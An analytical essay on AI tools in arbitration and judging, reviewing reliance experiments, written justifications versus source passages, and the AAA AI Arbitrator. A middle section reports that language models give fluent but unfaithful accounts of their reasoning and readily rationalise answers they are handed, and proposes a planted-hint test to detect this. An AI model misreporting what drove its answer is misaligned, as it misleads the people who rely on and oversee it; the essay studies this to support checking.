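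Withholding part of an explanation is a milder way to make people think. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, where people can check the answer, there seems to be little reason to withhold part of the explanation.

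In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave instructions, answers or both. According to Buijsman, those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that this earlier reliance left people less able to detect even obvious errors. An arbitrator could be in the same position if a vendor's update made a tool less accurate.

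### Links against written reasons

The memo on the late claim is prose, so the most relevant experiments use language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw an AI's answer, sometimes with a paragraph of reasons, sometimes with three links to sources, and sometimes with both. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly:

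| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, reasons and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The reasons made people more likely to agree with the AI in both columns. Links alone helped in both and gave people the best chance of correcting a wrong answer, but about two-thirds still got it wrong. The questions were deliberately hard, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

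If people behaved the same way with a more accurate tool, links and reasons together would produce more correct answers than links alone once the tool was right more than about 57% of the time. Above that rate, the right answers people accept because of the reasons would outnumber the errors they miss.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas legal tools sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims.

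Written reasons did help when they contradicted the answer. In the Brazil example, the AI answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants corrected 30.3% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory reasons, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent reasons. A memo that shows its dates and arithmetic is therefore safer than one that only states "too late", because a careful reader can check them for contradictions. But this check won't catch a wrong filing date that the memo uses consistently.

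### Three ways to check the same answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, directly compared source passages with written justifications. They gave 162 American adults three short news articles about threatened species, with five AI-generated answers for each article. The answers covered facts such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, an answer might place a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

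Each participant judged whether the answers were correct, using one of three aids. One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the question. The third had a justification written by a language model. The first three rows of the table are the researchers' results, and the last two follow from them:

| | Whole article | Three passages | Written justification |
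|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

People with the written justification missed more than half of the wrong answers, while people with passages missed about a fifth. This is the experiment's most important result, but a summary of overall accuracy would hide it, because the differences in overall accuracy among the three aids were not statistically significant.

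The catch rates come from simple algebra. If c is the share of wrong answers that people catch and 30% of answers are wrong, then

c = (right judgments − answers accepted + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the written justification, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. The figures are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers is an average, but Irons and colleagues also report that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than the other two groups.

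The written justification looks better if the tool is more accurate. Suppose that people behave the same way with 1,000 answers, of which only 100 are wrong:

| | Whole article | Three passages | Written justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 26 | 19 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected | 82 | 143 | 17 |
| Total mistakes | 108 | 162 | 77 |

People now make the fewest mistakes with the justification and the most with the passages. But in an arbitration, missing an error is worse than doubting a correct answer, because a missed error may decide the award. An arbitrator who doubts a passage can open the full document, which the participants could not do, and will usually find within a few minutes that the answer was right. For someone whose job is to catch errors, the passages are the better aid, provided that the full document is one click away.

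The type of answer also matters. For a single fact, such as a location, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than those with the justification. They also did somewhat better than those with passages, though this difference could be due to chance. Similarly, three passages might be enough to check the date the claimant served the notice of arbitration, but not a summary of two years of correspondence.

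The experiment probably understated how useful written justifications can be. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually asked a fairly small model to justify the answer it was given, so participants mostly read arguments for that answer, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong one. A stronger model that looked for errors, or set out the case for and against each answer, might have helped people more.

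The experiment was also an easy test for source passages because the wrong answers were mostly inventions, so a reader who found no mention of Alberta had good reason to be suspicious. A legal error often involves words that do appear in the source, such as a party's argument that the memo attributes to the judge. The participants were lay people reading short articles for a small payment. An arbitrator would know and care more, but would also have far more to read. The researchers also excluded articles for which people had barely used the aid. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people ignored the links, so a tool that displays the passage beside each sentence may work better than one that requires a click to see it.

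### Is the model's account of its reasoning true?

A written justification might still seem to show how the model reached its answer, which a source passage can't do. When Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people as they used ChatGPT, nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one of them thought the model had just been "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

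The sceptics have the better case. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. This rewards models for giving convincing explanations, but raters can't see whether those explanations match the calculation inside the model. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found they often don't, and others that found it is easy to get a model to rationalise false information.

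To produce the wrong answers for the experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent explanation. It did the same for the right answer. At most one of those explanations could describe how the model would have answered the question on its own. The justifications in the CSIRO experiment have the same defect, because the model was justifying answers it had been given.

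A planted hint offers a more direct test. A law firm could try it on its own tool with the limitation file:

1. Ask the tool several times whether the claim is late, and record its answers and reasons.
2. Add a line to a covering email in the file, such as "the senior partner is sure this claim is out of time", and ask again.
3. Pick out the cases in which the answer changed from "in time" to "too late".
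4. Count how many of the new explanations mention the partner's opinion.

If the answer regularly changes only when the hint is present, the hint is influencing it, and an explanation that discusses only the dates leaves out a cause of the answer. The share of changed answers whose explanations mention the hint is a rough measure of how well the model's explanations disclose what influenced its answers. An explanation that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else, and the test can't detect influences that nobody planted.

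This matters less to the arbitrator when the account describes the case than when it describes the model's own work. If the account says "The claimant filed in May 2024," the arbitrator can check that against the notice, even if the model reached its conclusion for some other reason. But no document in the file can confirm "I reviewed all the correspondence and found no agreement to suspend time," and an arbitrator who believes it may stop looking for the letter. The arbitrator would need a log of what the software opened to check that claim.

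### What could a look inside the model add?

A model's own account of its behaviour is unreliable, so researchers try to find the causes in the network itself. Buijsman describes techniques, pioneered by Anthropic, that can isolate the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Changing those parts changes what the model does, though not always in the way researchers intend, because the parts interact.

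This mainly helps the people who test and repair a tool, as the comparison with a junior lawyer suggested. Fok and Weld likewise expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing than for individual decisions. The bias chart in the parole experiment shows what can go wrong when a user gets information suited to an auditor. The chart described the tool as a whole, but the participants had to decide about one prisoner.

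An explanation can help a user when it exposes an obvious fault in the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this knows the diagnosis has no proper basis, although the patient may still have cancer. The legal equivalent would be a warning that the notice of arbitration had no effect on the memo's filing date. The arbitrator would then open the notice, and would not need to understand the network to do so.

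Producing such a warning from the network's internals is still difficult for a long file. In 2025, Anthropic's tracing method took hours of human work on prompts of a few dozen words. The arbitrator or the software can get some of the same information more crudely by removing the notice from the file and asking the question again several times. If the answer and the dates stay the same, the notice probably had little influence on them. The result can mislead if another document contains the same date. The method also works only for documents that somebody knows to test, so it would not reveal that the tool had never found the letter suspending the time limit.

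## Which kinds of support can safely stay opaque?

Explanations of a model do little for the person using it, so Buijsman proposes changing the tool's job instead. The final decision would have to be explicable, but the tool could stay opaque if a human can explain the decision without mentioning the tool. This is easiest when the tool's output is well separated from the decision, and hardest when the two have nearly the same content, as when a tool recommends rejecting a claim and an arbitrator has to decide whether to reject it. The arbitrator can then only follow the output or disagree with it, and the experiments suggest that people are not very good at judging which to do.

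Buijsman would not ban such tools outright, but their opacity is a strong reason to look for a different role for them first. Examples from medicine and insurance suggest some possible roles.

### Three arrangements that keep the tool apart

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors have to recognise quickly. Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a tool that lists hypotheses for the doctor to consider and suggests tests that would reduce the uncertainty, whereas a more obvious tool would estimate the patient's risk of sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it by pointing to them. Buijsman notes that this approach assumes doctors stay good at knowing which tests a patient needs. If they lose that skill, they will not notice when the tool fails to suggest a necessary test.

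Judges can use AI in a similar way. Wu reports that Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, sometimes has it suggest questions to ask a lawyer at a hearing. In the dispute about the late claim, the tool would prompt the arbitrator to ask when the claimant served the notice of arbitration and whether the parties ever agreed to suspend the time limit, instead of writing a memo that concludes the claim is too late. The award would then depend on the parties' answers and documents. A bad question wastes a few minutes. The claimant could still lose the case because the tool left a question out, but a list of questions probably gives the arbitrator less of an excuse to stop looking than a conclusion does.

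The second example is breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In Sweden, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) replaced one of them with an AI system. The radiologist and the AI read the scan independently, and if either flagged possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. Buijsman reports that this greatly reduced labour and increased the share of cancers found.

The radiologist and the AI answer the same question about the same scan, so this arrangement doesn't separate the content. It protects the radiologist's judgment by hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has answered. But if only the AI flags a scan, nobody can tell the patient why she has to come back, although the doctors who do the further tests can explain the diagnosis.

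The insurance example comes from another 2019 article by Zerilli and colleagues. A health insurer's software scores each claim and automatically pays those that score high enough, and the company regularly checks the software's accuracy. The rest go to an employee, who decides without AI help and knows only that the case is complicated and needs human attention. Employees pay a sizable share of these claims. People whose claims are paid have nothing to contest, and everyone else can get reasons from the employee who rejected their claim.

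This is hard to copy in a legal dispute, because a decision for the claimant is also a decision against the respondent, so neither outcome is safe to automate. England's online system for money claims comes closest. Meliniotis (2026) explains in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that if a defendant admits a debt but wants time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. The algorithm is used only after the defendant has conceded the main question.

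### Legal tasks, from search to recommendation

Applied to the tasks on the ladder, Buijsman's test gives mixed results. The table sets out what a judge can verify without knowing anything about the model, and what stays hidden even after a careful check:

| Task | What the judge can verify | What stays hidden | Can the tool stay opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | That each case exists and supports the point | Cases the search missed | Yes, if someone also searches another way |
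| Building a chronology | Each date, against its document | Events the tool left out | Yes, if both sides can correct it |
| Summarising pleadings | Each sentence, against the pleading | Arguments the tool dropped or played down | Only if the judge reads the pleadings on every disputed point |
| Drafting after the judge has decided | That the draft gives the judge's own result and reasons | Whether the reasons would have held up if the judge had written them out | Yes, if the judge removes or checks any new reasons |
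| Proposing reasons | That each reason is sound in fact and law | Equally good reasons for the other side | Yes, if it argues both sides and the judge knows the file |
| Recommending an outcome | That the stated reasons support the outcome | What the judge would have decided alone | Doubtful, unless the judge has already reached a view |

Drafting is an awkward case for Buijsman's test. A draft ruling has almost the same content as the decision, so a test based on content would make drafting one of the most suspect uses. But Rodriguez decides before asking for the draft, so the draft can't have produced the result. Jessner and Patterson, the judges in Los Angeles and Florida, told Wu that they also decide first. For drafting, the order of the steps matters more than how closely the output resembles the decision.

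Having a model draft the reasons after a judge has decided can still hide weak reasoning. A judge who writes out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they don't work and changes the result. A model given the result will usually produce a fluent justification for it, so the judge may never discover the weakness. Patterson described starting from a draft and then adding facts, case law and findings. That saves time, but by then the judge is looking for support for a fixed result. A simple precaution is to write down the main reasons in a few lines before asking for the draft, and to treat any other reason in the draft as unchecked.

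### How a chronology can decide a case

A tool can also steer a decision without recommending one. Suppose the arbitrator in the late-claim dispute asks for a chronology. The tool produces twelve entries, from the breach in March 2017 to the filing in May 2024. Every date is right, but the chronology leaves out the January 2022 letter that suspended the time limit. Any competent arbitrator who relied on it would conclude that the claim was late.

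The chronology's content is well separated from the decision, but in practice it settles the case as firmly as a memo with the conclusion "too late". It may be more dangerous, because a recommendation at least gives the reader something to disagree with. A summary of the pleadings has the same problem. If it gives the claimant's best argument half a sentence, the judge may reject the argument without having seen it in full.

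Buijsman's examples mostly avoid this because the human sees the raw material, either alongside the tool's output or instead of it, though the proposal doesn't emphasise their access to it. The doctor examines the patient, the radiologist sees the whole scan, and the insurance employee gets the whole claim. But a judge who uploads several hundred pages because there is no time to read them doesn't see the raw material. Whether a tool can safely stay opaque therefore depends on whether the human forms a view before seeing the tool's output, and whether the human has another way to find what the tool left out.

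As with the memo, the easiest remedy is to let both sides comment, since the claimant will probably point out the letter. This works less well for a list of cases if the lawyers used the same search tool.

### Does deciding first protect the judge?

If AI advice acts as an anchor, the obvious remedy is to reach a view before seeing it, but there is little evidence that this works. Everyone in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment answered before seeing the advice, and some still gave up right answers for wrong advice. Deciding first may reduce the influence of bad advice, but the experiment can't show that because it had no group that saw the advice first.

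A judge who has read the file and can give reasons for a view should be harder to sway than someone guessing about hotel reviews. This helps when the judge is right, but it makes a mistaken judge harder to correct.

Deciding first also leaves a record, which is a better argument for it and doesn't depend on how strong anchoring is. If a judge writes two lines about the likely result before opening the AI's analysis, comparing that note with the ruling shows the tool's influence. Over a few hundred cases, a court could count how often judges changed their minds after seeing the analysis and how those rulings fared on appeal. Without the first note, even the judge may not know whether the tool made any difference.

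Deciding first also takes up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, since the judge has to read the file. Rodriguez accepts this, at least in part, telling Wu "I'm doing my own preparation" and describing AI as an extra set of eyes. A court that bought a tool to clear a backlog may not be willing to give up that time.

### Does assistance hollow out judgment?

Meliniotis, who writes about construction disputes in England, thinks the damage goes beyond occasional bad advice. The argument starts from two conditions for the state to enforce a decision: a human author must be able to own the decision and answer for it, and a court must be able to supervise the process. An AI acting alone fails the first, however accurate it becomes.

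Meliniotis sees the greater threat in tribunals that use AI as an assistant. Suppose an adjudicator has hundreds of pages to read and 28 days to decide, as is typical in English construction adjudication. A tool can extract the issues and draft a decision. By the time the adjudicator starts thinking about the dispute, the tool has already selected which delays and notices are important and how to paraphrase each side. That framing anchors the adjudicator's later reasoning. After many such cases, the adjudicator has less reason to reconstruct a dispute without help, is less able to do so, and turns from an author into an editor or even a "mere publisher".

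Meliniotis warns that if tribunals accept that a machine can help produce a judgment, they will struggle to explain why a human should still sign it once machines become more accurate than most tribunals.

The article therefore permits much less than most guidance does. AI may do clerical work and, at most, help express conclusions the decision-maker has already reached independently. It should not summarise submissions, identify issues, weigh evidence or supply the substance of the reasons. This rule would probably allow Rodriguez's drafting, but it would exclude the summaries Rodriguez requests before a hearing. So Meliniotis reverses part of the ladder, treating a summary at the start as more dangerous than a draft at the end. The chronology that omits the letter suggests this is right, at least when nobody else reads the file.

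The rest of the argument is less convincing. Meliniotis treats the anchoring effect of summaries as common knowledge. Experiments do show that figures and suggestions can anchor judges, but it doesn't follow that an accurate summary corrected by both parties has a similar effect. The argument would also apply to human secretaries, who summarise submissions and draft reasons too. If those tasks are part of judgment itself, arbitrators have been delegating part of their judgment for decades.

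Meliniotis also offers a more workable standard in the article, which is that machine output cannot deserve enforcement "unless it is adopted and owned by a person". An arbitrator who skims the AI's draft and signs it has not adopted the result, but one who reads both submissions, compares them with the AI's summary and rewrites the draft where it is wrong surely has. A tool could have written the first summary in both cases. The difference is how much of the file the arbitrator read and how much time there was to disagree.

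A similar reply applies to the warning about future automation. If enforcement requires a person who can answer for the decision, better software doesn't weaken that requirement. Tribunals that use AI can keep it, provided their members really can answer for what they sign.

Meliniotis has a stronger argument about secrecy. In a 2012 case between Highlands and Islands Airports and Shetland Islands Council, a court considered an adjudicator who had sought an outside view without telling the parties. Meliniotis argues that a decision-maker may not secretly consult a friend about a live issue, and may not secretly consult an AI either. English law lets a secretary express views to the tribunal, but the parties normally know that the secretary exists. They should also know about the AI, because they can't correct a summary if they don't know about it.

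### What separation can cost

Withholding a good tool's answers from the decision-maker may also lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose an arbitrator working alone is right about time limits 80% of the time and a tool is right 90% of the time. An arbitrator who never sees the tool's answers would make ten more errors in every hundred decisions than one who simply followed them. Parties who lost because of those errors would take little comfort in the reasoning being entirely human.

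The arrangement from breast screening offers a way to keep some of this accuracy. The arbitrator and the tool each decide whether the claim is late, without seeing the other's answer, and the arbitrator looks again if they disagree. If their errors are independent, the results for 100 claims would be:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator right | 72 | 8 |
| Arbitrator wrong | 18 | 2 |

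They agree on 74 claims, and 72 of those answers are right, or about 97%. That leaves 26 disagreements. If the arbitrator resolves a share r of them correctly, then

overall accuracy = 0.72 + (0.26 × r).

If r is 80%, overall accuracy is 92.8%, which is better than either the arbitrator or the tool alone. Overall accuracy exceeds the tool's only if r is above 18/26, or about 69%. An arbitrator who kept every first answer would be right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, and overall accuracy would be 80%. The arbitrator therefore has to open the notice and search for the letter during the second look.

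The arbitrator's and the tool's errors won't be fully independent, because some files confuse everyone, and a letter missing from the file would mislead both. Agreement between them would then be less reassuring than the 97% figure suggests. The screening programme also saved labour by replacing one of two radiologists, but a sole arbitrator has no second reader to replace, so a tribunal would have to value the extra accuracy for its own sake. The method is also better suited to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is late, than to an award with thirty findings.

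### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit arbitration provider, has built a system at the far end of Buijsman's scale. Its AI Arbitrator, in use since November 2025, drafts a reasoned award for a human arbitrator to review and sign. *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the association's interview with its technology chief, Diana Didia, contrasts this system with tools that summarise documents or answer questions and leave the arbitrator "full judgment". The AI Arbitrator proposes outcomes, and the article describes its influence as intentional, on the grounds that people get tired and rushed while software can read every line.

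The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Both parties opt in and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
3. It writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it.
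4. It prepares summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and edits.
5. It analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback.
6. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed, signs and issues.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The system's drafts cite the record so that the human arbitrator can check each finding against its source, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

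The American Arbitration Association's website stresses that the AI does not decide cases on its own. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) describe the AI's role more openly, since they have the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The AI also selects a human arbitrator from the association's list to review that decision, although a party can object and get a replacement. The 2025 version of the rules had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision, and the association added "revising as needed" in February 2026. The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft, so the amendment mostly changed how the rules describe the job.

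The system handles disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. It began with low-value construction cases that raised no complex issues of fact or law, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, and now takes commercial cases too. Filing a claim costs $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Even if all the money went to the arbitrator, it would buy five hours of work at $500 an hour. That is enough time to read a forty-page file and decide the case afresh, but with a thousand pages the arbitrator would have to depend on the summaries.

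The American Arbitration Association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, but neither figure measures whether the awards are right. Its *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* mentions that the association monitors outcomes against those that experienced arbitrators reach, but gives no results. The rate at which arbitrators change the outcome in the draft would help, but it is ambiguous by itself. If they change 2 outcomes in 100, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. The association would also need arbitrators to decide some of the same files without seeing the drafts. If those arbitrators disagreed with the draft in 15 cases out of 100, that would suggest that seeing the draft changes the result in about 13. Someone would then have to determine whether those changes were for the better.

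Training the reviewers may not solve the problem. The association trains its arbitrators to review the AI's analyses. Buijsman describes an experiment by Candelon and colleagues (2023) with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem where the model missed relevant context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked alone. The drop was 29% for users who had received brief training in using the model and 16% for those who hadn't. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied the output more readily. GPT-4 is long out of date, and training people to use a tool is different from training them to find its mistakes, but the result is a reason to test the arbitrators' training before relying on it.

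The system's best safeguard is having the parties check the summaries, because they can catch omissions. A claimant would notice if the timeline left out the letter suspending the time limit, and could point this out in a comment that goes to the arbitrator. Meliniotis doubts that the check will work, since opponents seldom agree that a short synopsis is fair, but the check doesn't require them to agree.

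The safeguard stops halfway through the process, however. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, although the American Arbitration Association describes the platform as "not a black box". If the analysis treats a losing argument as the court's ruling, as the memo on *Marlow* did, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final. Afterwards, the arbitrator may correct clerical and arithmetical errors but may not change the decision on the claim. The parties also agree under the rules not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, so a loser who suspects that nobody really reviewed the draft has little chance of finding out. Showing the draft to both sides would fix much of this, but the likely loser would use it to reargue the whole case.

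Consent answers part of the objection. Parties who knowingly choose a machine's preliminary decision because it is cheap have less to complain about than parties whose arbitrator secretly used a chatbot. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, an article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes two tracks. In one, humans remain fully responsible for the facts, the reasoning and the award. In the other, an AI decides the merits, but only in small pilots for simple, low-value disputes, with explicit consent and a human check on legality and fair procedure. The AI Arbitrator falls between the two. A human is responsible for everything, but a machine writes the first draft of the findings and reasons.

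The American Arbitration Association (2026) also uses the same technology in a way that is easier to defend. Its Resolution Simulator gives one party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide a dispute. Even Meliniotis would let courts enforce a settlement reached with AI's help, because the parties are bound by their own agreement. But the simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A party could therefore run its case through the simulator, reword the weak parts and run it again before filing, which it could never do with a human arbitrator. If the rewording changes the predicted result while the facts stay the same, the arbitrator who later reviews the draft award will need to look past the wording that produced it.

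For the smaller files, the association could require arbitrators to read the submissions and record a provisional result before they open the draft. This would use up some of the time the drafts save, but the association could start with a random sample of cases. The sample would show how often arbitrators change their minds after reading the draft, and those arbitrators would have their own result to compare with it.
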